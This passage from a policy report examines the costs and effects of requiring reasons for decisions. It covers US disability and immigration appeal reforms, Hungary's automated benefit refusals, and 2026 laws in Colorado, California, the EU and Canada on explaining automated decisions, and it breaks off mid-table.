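Seven claimants sued a month after the trial started. Nearly four years later, in *Salling v. Bowen*, Judge Williams (1986) ordered the agency to stop the trial. He found that some hearings took three times as long as before and that claimants waited longer for a hearing. His most detailed figures came from the office in Kingsport, Tennessee.

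| Kingsport office | January–October 1982 | January–October 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 1,589 | 1,570 |
| Hearings held | 1,346 | 1,242 |
| Awards referred to the Appeals Council | 0 | 62 |

The number of cases closed fell by only about 1%. The average judge's monthly closures fell by 4%, from 43 in April 1982 to 41.2 in May 1983. Yet over those 13 months Kingsport fell from 13th to 22nd among 24 offices for average processing time. The queueing model predicts that a small loss of output can cause a drop like this in an office already near its limit. Kingsport also received over a hundred more claims in the 1983 period than in the same months of 1982.

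That increase in claims is one reason to doubt that the opponent caused the delay. The timing is another. According to the dates in the judgment, the share of Kingsport's cases older than 180 days rose from 7.6% to 11% between April and May 1982, months before the first representative started work. Joy Loving, who ran the project for the agency, listed other changes, including a larger share of cases about whether existing recipients were still disabled, a set of new rulings, and new office equipment. She found no evidence that the project had caused the backlogs.

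One item on Loving's list does seem to result from adding an opponent. Some of the new representatives had previously written decisions for the judges in the same offices. In April 1983 Kingsport had 212 cases waiting for a decision, compared with a regional average of 167. A tribunal that staffs the opposing side with its own decision writers should expect its written decisions to come out later, at least until it replaces those writers.

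The referrals caused the worst delays for individuals. One claimant with severe heart and muscle problems won in June 1983, but a representative referred the award and the Appeals Council sent the case back. The claimant died in January 1984, before a second hearing, and the representative then recommended paying the benefit. In several other cases, a second judge took about a year to reach the same result as the first, sometimes after calling medical experts at the government's expense.

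Williams held that the trial was unfair and failed the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. Bloch and colleagues think he went too far because he treated every award judges had made before the trial as correct. In their view, a representative who opposes more claims than judges used to reject may be catching mistakes. In terms of the earlier error-cost condition, Williams counted the harm that delay did to claimants but gave no value to avoiding wrongful payments. The Appeals Council's response to the referrals gives their objection some support, although the cases that came back with the same answer a year later count against it.

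Nobody measured what the opponent cost. In 1986 the agency planned a full cost study with matched comparison offices, which would have answered many of these questions, but the injunction came before the study could be carried out. The agency abandoned the project the following year for managerial, administrative and budgetary reasons.

Bloch and colleagues identify legal fees as a potentially very large expense. Under a federal statute, an agency that loses an adversarial hearing may have to pay the winner's legal fees unless its position was substantially justified. If 200,000 successful claimants a year each received $5,000, the agency would owe $1 billion. The exception might not reduce that bill much, since 85% of claimants' fee applications after court cases in 1989–90 succeeded. The calculation assumes that most winning claimants would qualify, so it indicates the possible scale of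 the expense rather than forecasting it.

The people Bloch and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted somebody to obtain complete medical records early, and few thought a government advocate should do it. The researchers therefore recommended a non-adversarial role that would help every claimant, including those without a lawyer. In Rosa's case, an official with no duty to defend the refusal would ask her employer about the back payment.

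### Immigration appeals without an opinion

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Department of Justice, reviews immigration judges' decisions on whether people must leave the country. It received 14,233 cases in 1994 and 28,146 in 1998, according to the department's *streamlining appeals process 1999* (1999). In October 1999, the department introduced a rule allowing an *affirmance without opinion*, in which a single Board member confirms the immigration judge's decision without giving reasons. The member may do this only after concluding that the result was correct, that any errors were harmless, and that the issues were either settled by precedent or too slight to need a written opinion.

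In 2002 the department went further and required members to use this procedure whenever a case met the conditions. Regulations fix the wording of the order, so members may not add to it.

People who lose in this way still have the immigration judge's reasons, which become the final decision that a court reviews, so the reform removed only the second explanation. But the order leaves out any errors the member noticed and considered harmless, so someone who pointed out a mistake in the judge's reasoning cannot tell whether the Board rejected the point or accepted it and thought it made no difference.

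The backlog at the Board of Immigration Appeals peaked at more than 56,000 cases in February 2002, and over 10,000 of these had been waiting for at least three years, according to the Department of Justice. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts and the Board, reports in *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006) that the backlog had fallen to about 28,000 cases by January 2006, although more than 40,000 new appeals and other matters arrived each year.

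It is hard to say how much of this came from leaving out reasons. AILA, the association of American immigration lawyers, told Congress that the Board and its staff had been growing around the time of the 1999 rule. In 2002 the department also made single members responsible for most cases, stopped the Board from reviewing the facts afresh, and cut the number of Board positions from 23 to 11. By the 2005 fiscal year, fewer than 20% of the Board's decisions were affirmances without opinion. Members who don't have to re-examine the facts or agree on a text with two colleagues save time even when they write an opinion, so these other changes may have mattered more than leaving out reasons.

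Nor did single-member review clearly shorten the wait for each person. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) cites a 2012 audit by the department's inspector general:

| | One member | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| Average processing time as the agency counted it | 54 days | 76 days |
| Average time for the whole appeal | 372 days | 361 days |

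The agency started its count at different points for single-member and three-member reviews, and both starting points left out most of the wait. By the agency's measure, single-member reviews were 22 days faster, but over the whole appeal they were 11 days slower. Because the two groups contain different cases, this does not show that panels are quicker. But the choice between them made little difference to elapsed time compared with the nine or ten months that the agency's measure left out.

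### More cases in the federal courts

A person who loses before the Board can appeal to a federal court of appeals. According to the 2006 statement, about 5% of Board decisions were appealed there before 2002 and about 30% by 2006. The Washington Times (2008), also using agency figures, reports a rise from 8% in 2002 to 30% in 2007. The courts went from about 125 new cases a month to more than 1,000. The agency estimated that there would have been only about 200 a month at the old appeal rate.

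Most of the increase fell on two courts. In the year before the 2002 reform, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, received 533 immigration appeals, and the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, received 2,670. In the 2005 fiscal year they received 2,550 and 6,583. (The statement labels these figures monthly, but they are larger than its monthly total for the whole country and must be annual.)

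Between August 2002 and January 2006, the Board's backlog fell by an average of about 680 cases a month. By the end of that period, the courts were receiving at least 800 more cases a month than they would have at the old rate. A court case also takes far more work than a case in the Board's backlog, because it involves government lawyers and usually three judges.

The error-cost condition gives a rough test of whether such a trade is worth making. If the reform caused the entire rise of 25 percentage points, it added 25 court cases per 100 Board decisions. To come out ahead, the Board would have had to save an average of more than a quarter of the cost of a court case on each decision. If the reform caused only a fifth of the rise, the saving would have had to exceed a twentieth of that cost. The agency published neither the saving per decision nor the cost of a court case, so its statement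 doesn't show whether the government as a whole spent more or less.

Missing opinions cannot explain the whole rise. Affirmances without opinion made up fewer than 20 of every 100 decisions, so even if all of them had ended up in court, at least 10 of the 30 court cases would have come from the other 80. That is a rate of at least 12.5%, more than twice the old one, among people who received an opinion or some other kind of order. The shorter opinions of single members may have left some of these people dissatisfied, but other causes seem likely.

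The agency suggested two reasons why more people went to court. At first, many were challenging the new rules, which every federal appeals court upheld. Later, faster decisions at the Board may have given people more reason to file in court, because delays at the Board no longer postponed deportation and a court case could. If this is right, speeding up one stage can lengthen the next even when the reasons given for decisions are just as good as before.

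A third possibility is that more immigrants were losing. A survey in the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* found that the Board ruled against immigrants more often as it decided cases faster. Only the immigrant can take a Board decision to court, so when the Board rejects more appeals, more cases will go to court even if immigrants who lose are no more likely to sue than before.

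The results in court do not fit well with the idea that people went to court mainly to gain time. The agency said that courts still upheld more than 90% of Board decisions, about the same share as before. If the hundreds of extra cases each month had been hopeless, that share should have risen. A stable share also means that successful challenges grew with the number of cases, from at most about 12 a month to perhaps 100. But the agency was defending its reform, and it was relying on feedback from some courts and its own litigation office.

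### When only one answer needs reasons

The immigration rule makes it easier to uphold an immigration judge's decision than to change it. A Board member who thinks the judge got the right result can issue a standard order, but one who wants a different result has to write her own order or send the case to a panel. This could have contributed to the rise in rulings against immigrants, although the Board had also stopped reconsidering the facts, which would have had the same effect.

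An agency could easily create the same imbalance when it asks staff to check automated recommendations. Suppose the officer reviewing Rosa's refusal can confirm the system's recommendation with one click but must write a statement of reasons to override it. Let p be the probability, in the officer's view, that the refusal is wrong. Let v be the effort she would be willing to spend to get the case right, and w the effort of writing the reasons. If she confirms, her expected loss is p·v. If she overrides, she may be making a mistake herself, which gives an expected loss of (1 − p)·v, and she also has to write. She therefore overrides only if

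p > 1/2 + w/(2v)

Suppose a reviewer thinks getting a case right is worth an hour of her effort, and writing reasons for an override takes 20 minutes. She will override a refusal only if she thinks the chance that it is wrong is above 1/2 + 20/120, or two-thirds. If she thinks the chance is 60%, she will confirm the refusal anyway. If the reasons took longer than an hour, she would never override. If her manager gives her more cases, each minute becomes more valuable to her, so the threshold rises even though no rule has changed.

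| What the officer must explain | She overrides if she thinks the refusal is wrong with a probability above |
|---|---|
| Neither decision | 50% |
| Both decisions | 50% |
| Only an override | 67% |
| Only a confirmation | 33% |

Requiring officers to explain both confirmations and overrides takes more time in total than requiring reasons for only one, but it doesn't favour either decision. The agency could also ask for reasons in a random sample of confirmations. If the officer must explain one confirmation in four and cannot predict which, her expected writing time per confirmation is 5 minutes instead of none, and the threshold for overriding falls to 62.5%.

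Some agencies would consider a high threshold for overrides an advantage. If the system is right more often than the staff, discouraging overrides will prevent more mistakes than it causes. In Liu's experiment, writing reasons also reduced the influence of an irrelevant fact on judges, so the remaining overrides may be better ones. But if officers must give reasons only for overrides, this check is missing when they agree with the system. An officer who accepts a bad recommendation because she is tired or hasn't read the file writes nothing, so she has no occasion to notice the mistake.

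Such a duty also makes the records harder to interpret. A low override rate could mean that the system is accurate or that disagreeing with it is too much trouble, and a manager who sees only the rate cannot tell which.

### The backlog returns

The Board kept the power to affirm without an opinion, but its backlog grew from 37,285 appeals in the 2015 fiscal year to 202,946 at the end of 2025. Nearly 100,000 appeals arrived that year, according to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. The Board completed 11,473 in the final quarter, a pace of about 46,000 a year. Because about twice as many appeals arrive as the Board decides, modest time savings on written reasons only slow the backlog's growth. To keep up, each of the Board's 15 authorised members would have to decide about 27 appeals every working day, or one every 18 minutes.

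In February 2026 the Justice Department tried to end most of the Board's review. Under its new rule, the Board would dismiss an appeal automatically unless a majority of the permanent members voted within 10 days of filing to consider it. The Board would issue the dismissal in writing within 15 days of filing, and the immigration judge's reasons would again be the final explanation. The rule also cut the time for filing most appeals from 30 days to 10.

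The department argued that full review almost never changed the outcome. Over nearly two years, the Board had upheld only 123 of 55,065 appeals on their merits, or about 1 in 450. If that were the true rate of error, reviewing every case in full would be worth the cost only if each error was extremely harmful, as wrongful deportation to a dangerous country may be. But the figure leaves out cases that the Board sent back to an immigration judge, some of which the appellant could have gone on to win. Board members could also confirm decisions without explaining why, so the figure, like a low rate of overrides, may reflect cursory review rather than few errors.

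The department did not expect losing parties to go to court more often than before, and called the opposite prediction illogical. It accepted, however, that faster decisions could mean more court cases each year. It reasoned that anyone who would have gone to court after losing at the Board would still do so after a dismissal. This reasoning omits people who would have won at the Board and would now have to sue, and people whom a reasoned answer might have persuaded to stop. In 2006, the Executive Office itself had described a sixfold increase in the rate at which losing parties went to court after an earlier attempt to speed up the Board. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *CGRS Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* warned of harmful effects on the federal appeals courts.

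We will not find out soon who was right, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down much of the rule the day before it was due to take effect. The court ruled in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026) that the department should have invited public comment first. *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) confirmed in June that several provisions remained blocked while others applied.

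Under one change that survived, the two sides in some adversarial cases now file their written arguments at the same time. They used to file one after the other, so the second could answer the first. The old exchange took six weeks if each side used its full 21 days, and the new one takes 20 days. That saves about three weeks, a small part of an appeal that might last a year. The department maintains that replies rarely add anything useful. If it is right, the Board's decisions should be no worse in a few years' time, but researchers will have trouble separating this effect from those of other changes there.

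### Hungary's automated refusals

In the American reforms, someone had explained the original decision, but Hungary's automated system sometimes provides no usable explanation until the case reaches court. Csatlós (2025), in *Automation in Action*, studied files from 2023 and 2024 at the administrative court in Szeged. As in the first version of Rosa's case, the programs behind these decisions look up data in public registers and apply fixed if-then rules, without machine learning.

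Hungarian law allows an authority to leave out the reasons when it gives applicants what they asked for and nobody else's interests are at stake. This saves effort at little risk, because a person who has received a certificate rarely needs to know why. But Csatlós objects that refusals have become nearly as brief as these approvals.

One family lost a childcare benefit through a decision that named the child, cited two provisions of the family support law and stated that "the above-mentioned circumstance" had ended the entitlement, without saying what the circumstance was. It could have been the child's third birthday, the end of compulsory schooling for twins, or the tenth birthday of a child with a disability. The parent replied that nothing in the family's situation had changed, and sued. The authority first explained in its defence to the lawsuit that the child, who was disabled, had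 turned ten. The court had no power under the law to change the result.

A sentence giving the child's age would probably have prevented this lawsuit. The authority wrote its reasons anyway, but later, for a court, in a case it was bound to win. The parent spent time on a hopeless claim when they could have been finding out about other support.

In disputes over the electoral register, the delay did more damage. The system rejects an application if the details do not match official records, even if the only mismatch is a misspelt name or the historical name of a birthplace. Applicants could fix such an error by applying again, but the rejection doesn't identify the error. They often learned what it was from the court's decision, after the registration deadline had passed. The court usually had to confirm that the rejection was lawful, since the data did not match.

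Explanations would not resolve every case. Some patients who claimed travel costs for hospital treatment were automatically refused because the hospital had not recorded their request. They may know why they lost and still be unable to prove that they made the request. They need an inquisitorial reviewer to question the hospital. In the electoral cases, the court had limited means of gathering evidence and could not establish whether the computer system had caused the mistake.

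Hungary has also largely abolished review inside the administration, so a person who contests one of these decisions normally has to go straight to court. With an internal complaint stage, an official could look up the child's birthday and explain the refusal in a short letter. Instead, as Csatlós describes, judges have to reconstruct the facts and the legal basis of unexplained refusals from the authority's defence, which is work that belonged in the original decision.

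Csatlós gives no figures for cost or delay and acknowledges that the sample is too small to generalize from. Court files also contain only challenged decisions. The system may have issued many thousands of correct refusals that nobody questioned, and some wrong ones that the recipients did not understand well enough to contest.

The argument for giving better reasons is still stronger here than in the American cases, because they would cost little. An immigration official has to write a new opinion for each appeal. A program that stops a benefit on a child's tenth birthday already contains the rule and the fact that triggered it, and its designers could have it print both. The programming would be a one-time expense with almost no added cost per decision, so even a small reduction in lawsuits would cover it. The same is true of Rosa's income ceiling, but not of a machine-learning score.

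## Laws on automated decisions: explanations, deadlines and official cost estimates

Most decisions are harder to explain than ending a benefit when a child turns ten, so lawmakers who want explanations have looked for ways to limit how many a company or agency must write. Some laws require an explanation only after a refusal, or only for people who ask. Others set a deadline, or require a fuller explanation when the decision has more serious consequences.

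These were the main rules in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who gets an explanation | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Anyone an automated tool helped to refuse, or to give much worse terms | 30 days after the decision | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order limits enforcement |
| California privacy regulations | People who ask about an important automated decision | 45 days, extendable to 90 | Existing systems must comply by 1 January 2027 |
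| US federal rule on approving treatment | Doctors whose request an insurer denies | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 7 days | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who ask after a harmful decision based on a high-risk system | None in the article | Main high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Canada's federal directive | Depends on the stakes | With the decision when stakes are high | In force |

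### Colorado's notice after a refusal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) imposes duties on a business when an automated tool's output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision about a person and affects the result. The act covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but largely exempts insurers and health-care organisations that are subject to other rules. It would probably not cover Rosa's heating allowance either. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments to be outside the act's scope.

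If a lender in Denver refuses Rosa a loan partly because a program gave her a low score, the lender has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the program's role in it. The letter must also explain her rights and how to ask for more information. If she asks, she can learn the program's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

All of this could be accurate without explaining why she lost. The lender might tell her that it relied on a named program supplied with tax data, without mentioning that the data counted her back payment as regular income. The act's notice describes the system's role, which is closer to a model explanation than to a statement of reasons, but it gives little of either.

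The first draft of the state's rules would have closed much of this gap. National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft required businesses to give the principal reasons "with specificity", and that a business would have broken the rules if it could not explain how its tool influenced the decision. After the state revised the draft in October, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a comment that still asked for reasons specific to each decision. Her summary, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, gives the example of a job applicant who can do little with the knowledge that the employer considered "employment information". If the applicant learns that the system recorded four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can check the record or question how the employer applied the criterion.

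Rosa may also ask the lender to correct inaccurate personal data, so she can get the back payment reclassified. But the act does not require the lender to correct a prediction or score. If her data are accurate but the score is unreasonable, she needs a person to review the case.

In Colorado, a lender may withhold the information to protect a trade secret and tell Rosa that it has done so. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the European court wanted an authority or a court to see the disputed material and weigh the interests. Colorado's approach is much cheaper because nobody has to read the confidential files, but Rosa cannot tell whether the secrecy was justified.

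### What became lighter

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems that made an important decision or were a substantial factor in one. The state spent two years trying to amend the law before replacing it. The new law moves away from impact assessments and broad internal governance towards notices, corrections and human review, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) also describes a shift towards disclosure about adverse outcomes. Companies no longer need a risk-management programme or have a general duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

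This changes when companies bear the costs. An impact assessment costs roughly the same whether the system refuses ten people or ten thousand, and the company pays for it before anybody complains. Notices and reviews cost little until people start using them. A small firm with few refusals gains most from the change, while a large lender whose customers complain often might save very little.

Duties to individuals also became lighter. The 2024 act required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The 2026 act requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Almost any review is technically feasible if a company hires enough people, so the new test lets companies cite cost as a reason to refuse it.

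Whether to require reasons depends on more than cost. A lender might consider a $90 review commercially unreasonable even if a wrong refusal costs the applicant $2,000. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft addressed this by reversing the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs, so that the business would have had to show why a review was unreasonable. The state's final rules also set out when a company may decline a review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

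### Proving that a person decided

A business has no duties under the act if the tool did not really influence the decision. Rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make this exemption hard to claim, though many employers would say it covers them because a manager always makes the final choice. If a tool ranks or scores a candidate and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the tool influenced the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions.

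The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. In the rules' example, a manager reads work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees the scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with records of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the candidate at the top of the list.

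Most employers with large numbers of applicants will probably find it cheaper to explain a hiring tool than to rebut the presumption by proving that nobody relied on it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer with several hundred applications that uses a tool to rank them and mainly interviews the highest scorers. If there were 300 applicants, reading each application independently for ten minutes would take 50 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the law applies, software can send the notices, and if 2% of applicants ask for a 90-minute human review, the six reviews take nine hours.

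Evidence that the employer has sometimes decided against the tool's advice also helps, so Colorado gives employers an incentive to keep some disagreements on file. The agency in the earlier example gave staff an incentive to agree with the system, because it demanded reasons only for overrides. Colorado's approach could encourage managers to think for themselves, or it could lead them to override the tool in a few unimportant cases just to create a record.

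### Ten, fifteen and forty-five days

Once a rejected applicant asks for more information, the employer has 15 days to supply it. If she asks for human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. The rules also forbid using AI to assist in the review, so the employer cannot save time by having another program draft the answer.

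An applicant who receives her notice on day 30 and immediately asks for a review could get her answer on day 75. That is slightly faster than the 90 days that the EU's dispute settlement bodies normally have, but this reviewer works for the company, whereas those bodies are independent of it.

A 45-day limit requires an average far below 45 days, because some cases always take much longer than others. In the simple queue with one decision-maker, the share of cases that take longer than t days is

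e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × t)

To meet the deadline in at least 99 cases out of 100, the employer needs spare capacity of at least ln(100)/45, or about 0.1 cases a day. The average case then takes about ten days. An employer that aimed for an average of 40 days would miss the deadline in about a third of its cases.

| Share of cases allowed to miss 45 days | Spare capacity needed | Average time per case |
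|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.02 cases a day | 41 days |
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 cases a day | 20 days |
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 cases a day | 10 days |

The reviewer needs the same amount of spare capacity whether one request or twenty arrive each day. This is a tiny share of the reviewer's time at a large company, but a small employer's reviewer who has another job may have to drop other work whenever a request comes in.

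### An act that nobody can yet enforce

Businesses began preparing for the rules before they were final. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general must first issue a formal opinion, and the rules become final 20 days after publication. They would therefore have to be published by 12 December to be final when the act takes effect.

Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the original act in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. On 27 April 2026 the court approved an agreed order restricting enforcement of both the old act and its replacement. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. The attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and Moore & Van Allen note that xAI may never make it.

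Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) describes the order as barring enforcement, and even investigation, of violations that occur up to the end of that 14-day period. On this reading, a company that sends no notices in the first weeks, for example to people refused a loan in January, might never face enforcement for it, even if the state wins. The act itself remains valid, and Legal 500 advises businesses to keep preparing.

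Enforcement will be lenient afterwards too. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible. People who receive no explanation cannot sue under the act. This keeps companies' legal costs down, but it also removes the later appeals that giving reasons is supposed to prevent, so Colorado's experience will provide little evidence on whether better explanations reduce litigation.

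### Objections from businesses and applicants

The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026), which represents consumer lenders, complained mainly about time, warning that businesses might have two months or less to prepare once the requirements were settled. Even a lender that added a separate Colorado page to an existing federal notice would have to draft the page, connect it to its lending systems and train staff. Human review would also require qualified reviewers with access to the evidence and a way to track their work.

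The lenders have a point about training reviewers, but federal law has long required them to give specific reasons for refusing credit. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Colorado accepts the federal notice if it also contains what the state requires, and the additional statement about the tool can be brief. Rosa's lender should therefore be able to do most of the extra writing once, when it designs the letter.

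Technology companies objected to how much the act covers. CCIA (2026), an industry association, wanted Colorado to tighten its threshold and pointed to California, where a tool must replace or substantially replace a human decision. The October draft moved closer to California's standard but kept a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) emphasises that companies still get no general exemption for having a person check every output. The experiments on AI advice support Colorado here. People who see a recommendation often accept it when it is wrong, so an exemption for any human check would benefit employers even when the check is careless.

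Another objection is that such a rule could stop employers from using some vendors' tools. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers that, under the August draft, they could not use a tool in Colorado if the vendor could not give the principal reasons for an individual result. Losing these tools could be the largest cost of the rule, and it would not be included in a count of staff hours. Excluding them may also be the rule's purpose, because if nobody can explain a score, a reviewer has little to check and the applicant can only hope that a second person disagrees with it. Vendors whose systems can produce reasons would presumably gain the customers that others lost.

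USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*, written for firms that handle mortgage defaults, warns that human intervention can slow down the process, though it gives no figures. A review that starts after a refusal does not delay anyone whose application succeeds, but in a mortgage default the company is the one that wants to act. If it must reconsider before repossessing a home, the lender bears the cost of waiting and the homeowner may benefit. Thornhill asked for protection against avoidable harm during a review because a homeowner might otherwise win the review after losing the house.

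### California lets an appeal replace an opt-out

California's rules cover a similar set of decisions but apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A company has to explain how the system worked and what result it produced for a person only if that person asks. People can also opt out of automated decision-making in advance.

A company need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. According to Legal 500, the reviewer must understand the output, consider relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Some hiring decisions have narrower exceptions with their own conditions.

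Allowing appeals will usually be cheaper than allowing opt-outs. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a lender that refuses 30% of them. If 4% of all applicants opt out, staff must decide 400 applications by hand, including many that the system would have approved immediately. If 4% of the refused applicants appeal, staff review only 120 applications, 280 fewer, and all of them are decisions that applicants dispute. But applicants can no longer keep their data out of the system, and they need to know enough about a refusal to decide whether to appeal.

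The California Privacy Protection Agency had to estimate the cost of its rules. In 2024, it first estimated that the whole package, including security audits and risk assessments, would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. The agency then narrowed the rules on automated decisions. CalMatters reported in May 2025 that this cut the agency's first-year estimate for those rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

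That is a fall of 83%, and most of it must come from covering fewer businesses and fewer uses, not from a much quicker way to explain a refusal. The two figures therefore reflect a decision about who has to give explanations, and they don't show that explanation is expensive or has become cheap.

The estimate also covers costs in more detail than wrong decisions. The 2024 assessment put a monetary value only on the benefits of preventing cybercrime, which the security audits were meant to do. Its total did not include the benefit to a person who gets a job because a human corrected an automated rejection.

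### Health insurers must be faster and more specific

American doctors often need an insurer's approval, called *prior authorization*, before they treat a patient. Federal rules now require insurers to answer faster and explain more, which makes the rules the most direct legal test of whether faster answers and fuller explanations conflict. They apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

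In January 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, issued rules on how insurers handle requests to approve care in advance. Since January 2026 insurers in those programmes have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven calendar days. Medicare Advantage insurers, the private companies that cover many older Americans, previously had 14 days for ordinary requests. Insurers must also give the doctor a specific reason for any denial. The rules do not cover prescription drugs.

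Halving the deadline is compatible with requiring more in the letter, because the deadline covers waiting time as well as writing time. A nurse or doctor at the insurer might need ten minutes to write a useful reason, while the request may have spent most of its two weeks in a queue or waiting for medical records. CMS expected the whole package to save about $15 billion over ten years, largely because electronic requests would reduce paperwork in doctors' offices. The agency was counting on better data exchange to make faster decisions possible, as Appeals Centre Europe does when it presses platforms for content.

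Insurers had to publish their first annual figures by the end of March 2026, including approvals, denials, successful appeals, and the average and median time to a decision. Researchers can use these figures to see whether insurers became faster, but a denial that says only "not medically necessary" counts the same as one that names the missing test result. To learn whether insurers also gave specific reasons, somebody would have to read a sample of denial letters.

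The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023, before the change, Medicare Advantage insurers received almost 50 million requests and denied 3.2 million of them, wholly or partly. People appealed 11.7% of these denials (roughly 374,000), and 81.7% of the appeals (roughly 306,000) succeeded at least in part.

Suppose specific reasons raised the appeal rate to 15% by showing doctors which document to send. Insurers would handle about 106,000 more appeals a year. If the same proportion succeeded, about 86,000 more patients would get at least some of the treatment they had asked for. An insurer that counted only its staff hours would consider the rule a failure, even though the rule was partly meant to prevent wrongful denials. The 86,000 figure is probably too high, because the new appeals might well be weaker than the old ones and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends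 better evidence.

Some states restrict the use of AI more directly. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer may still let software approve a request.

This reverses the imbalance in the immigration appeals, where one person could uphold a decision easily but needed more work to change it. In California the denial is what costs extra. Let c be the price of a treatment, q the chance that a doctor would deny it, and d the cost of the doctor's time. The insurer saves money by sending the request to a doctor only if

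q × c > d

If the doctor's time costs $50 per request and she would deny one request in ten, the insurer should let the software approve everything that costs less than $500. Patients get quick answers to cheap requests, and doctors spend their time on expensive ones. The insurer will also pay for a few cheap treatments that a doctor would have refused, and premiums ultimately cover the cost.

The rule works only if the doctor really reads the file. A doctor who has a minute per case and sees the software's recommendation to deny will probably follow it, in which case the law adds little beyond a signature. For the same reason, Colorado requires employers to prove, among other things, that there was sufficient time for the review.

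### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk system. The right applies when the system influenced a decision with legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The requirement to explain the main elements is closer to a statement of reasons than anything in Colorado's act.

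Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so somebody like CK, the Austrian refused a phone contract, would probably still use data protection law.

Under this article, Rosa can ask for an explanation if an agency refuses her because a machine-learning system gave her a high risk score. If the agency refuses her because a simple program compared her income with a ceiling, the program may not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The simple program's decision would be far easier to explain, but she would have to rely on ordinary administrative law to get that explanation. The Hungarian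 families in the Szeged court files would be in the same position.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 will start to apply in practice. The Act's main provisions were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the principal obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Legal 500 reports. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those obligations, in a section on remedies, so a claimant could argue that the postponement does not affect it. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk appear to have been postponed too, and without them it is hard to say whom the article covers. Most organisations will probably treat December 2027 as the start date.

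The article sets no deadline, so organisations have more freedom over timing than under the data protection rules, which normally require an answer within a month. National authorities and courts will have to decide how long an organisation may take.

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. It expected organisations using such a system to spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The European Parliament added the right to an explanation later, during the negotiations, so none of these figures can include its cost.

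If an employee's time costs €40 an hour, the oversight figure pays for 125 to 200 hours a year. If staff spent an hour on each explanation, 125 to 200 requests would use up the whole amount and leave nothing for supervising the system. A large bank could receive that many requests in a week, while a school might never receive one.

### Canada matches the explanation to the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal government departments. Before using an automated system, a department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The levels reflect how much the system's decisions could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, and how hard the effects would be to reverse. The effects range from brief and reversible at Level I to permanent at Level IV.

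The duty to explain rose in steps under the directive as first issued in 2019. The example below assumes that a department refuses 1,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for an explanation, and each explanation takes 20 minutes to write.

| Impact level | Explanation required in 2019 | Staff time per year in the example |
|---|---|---|
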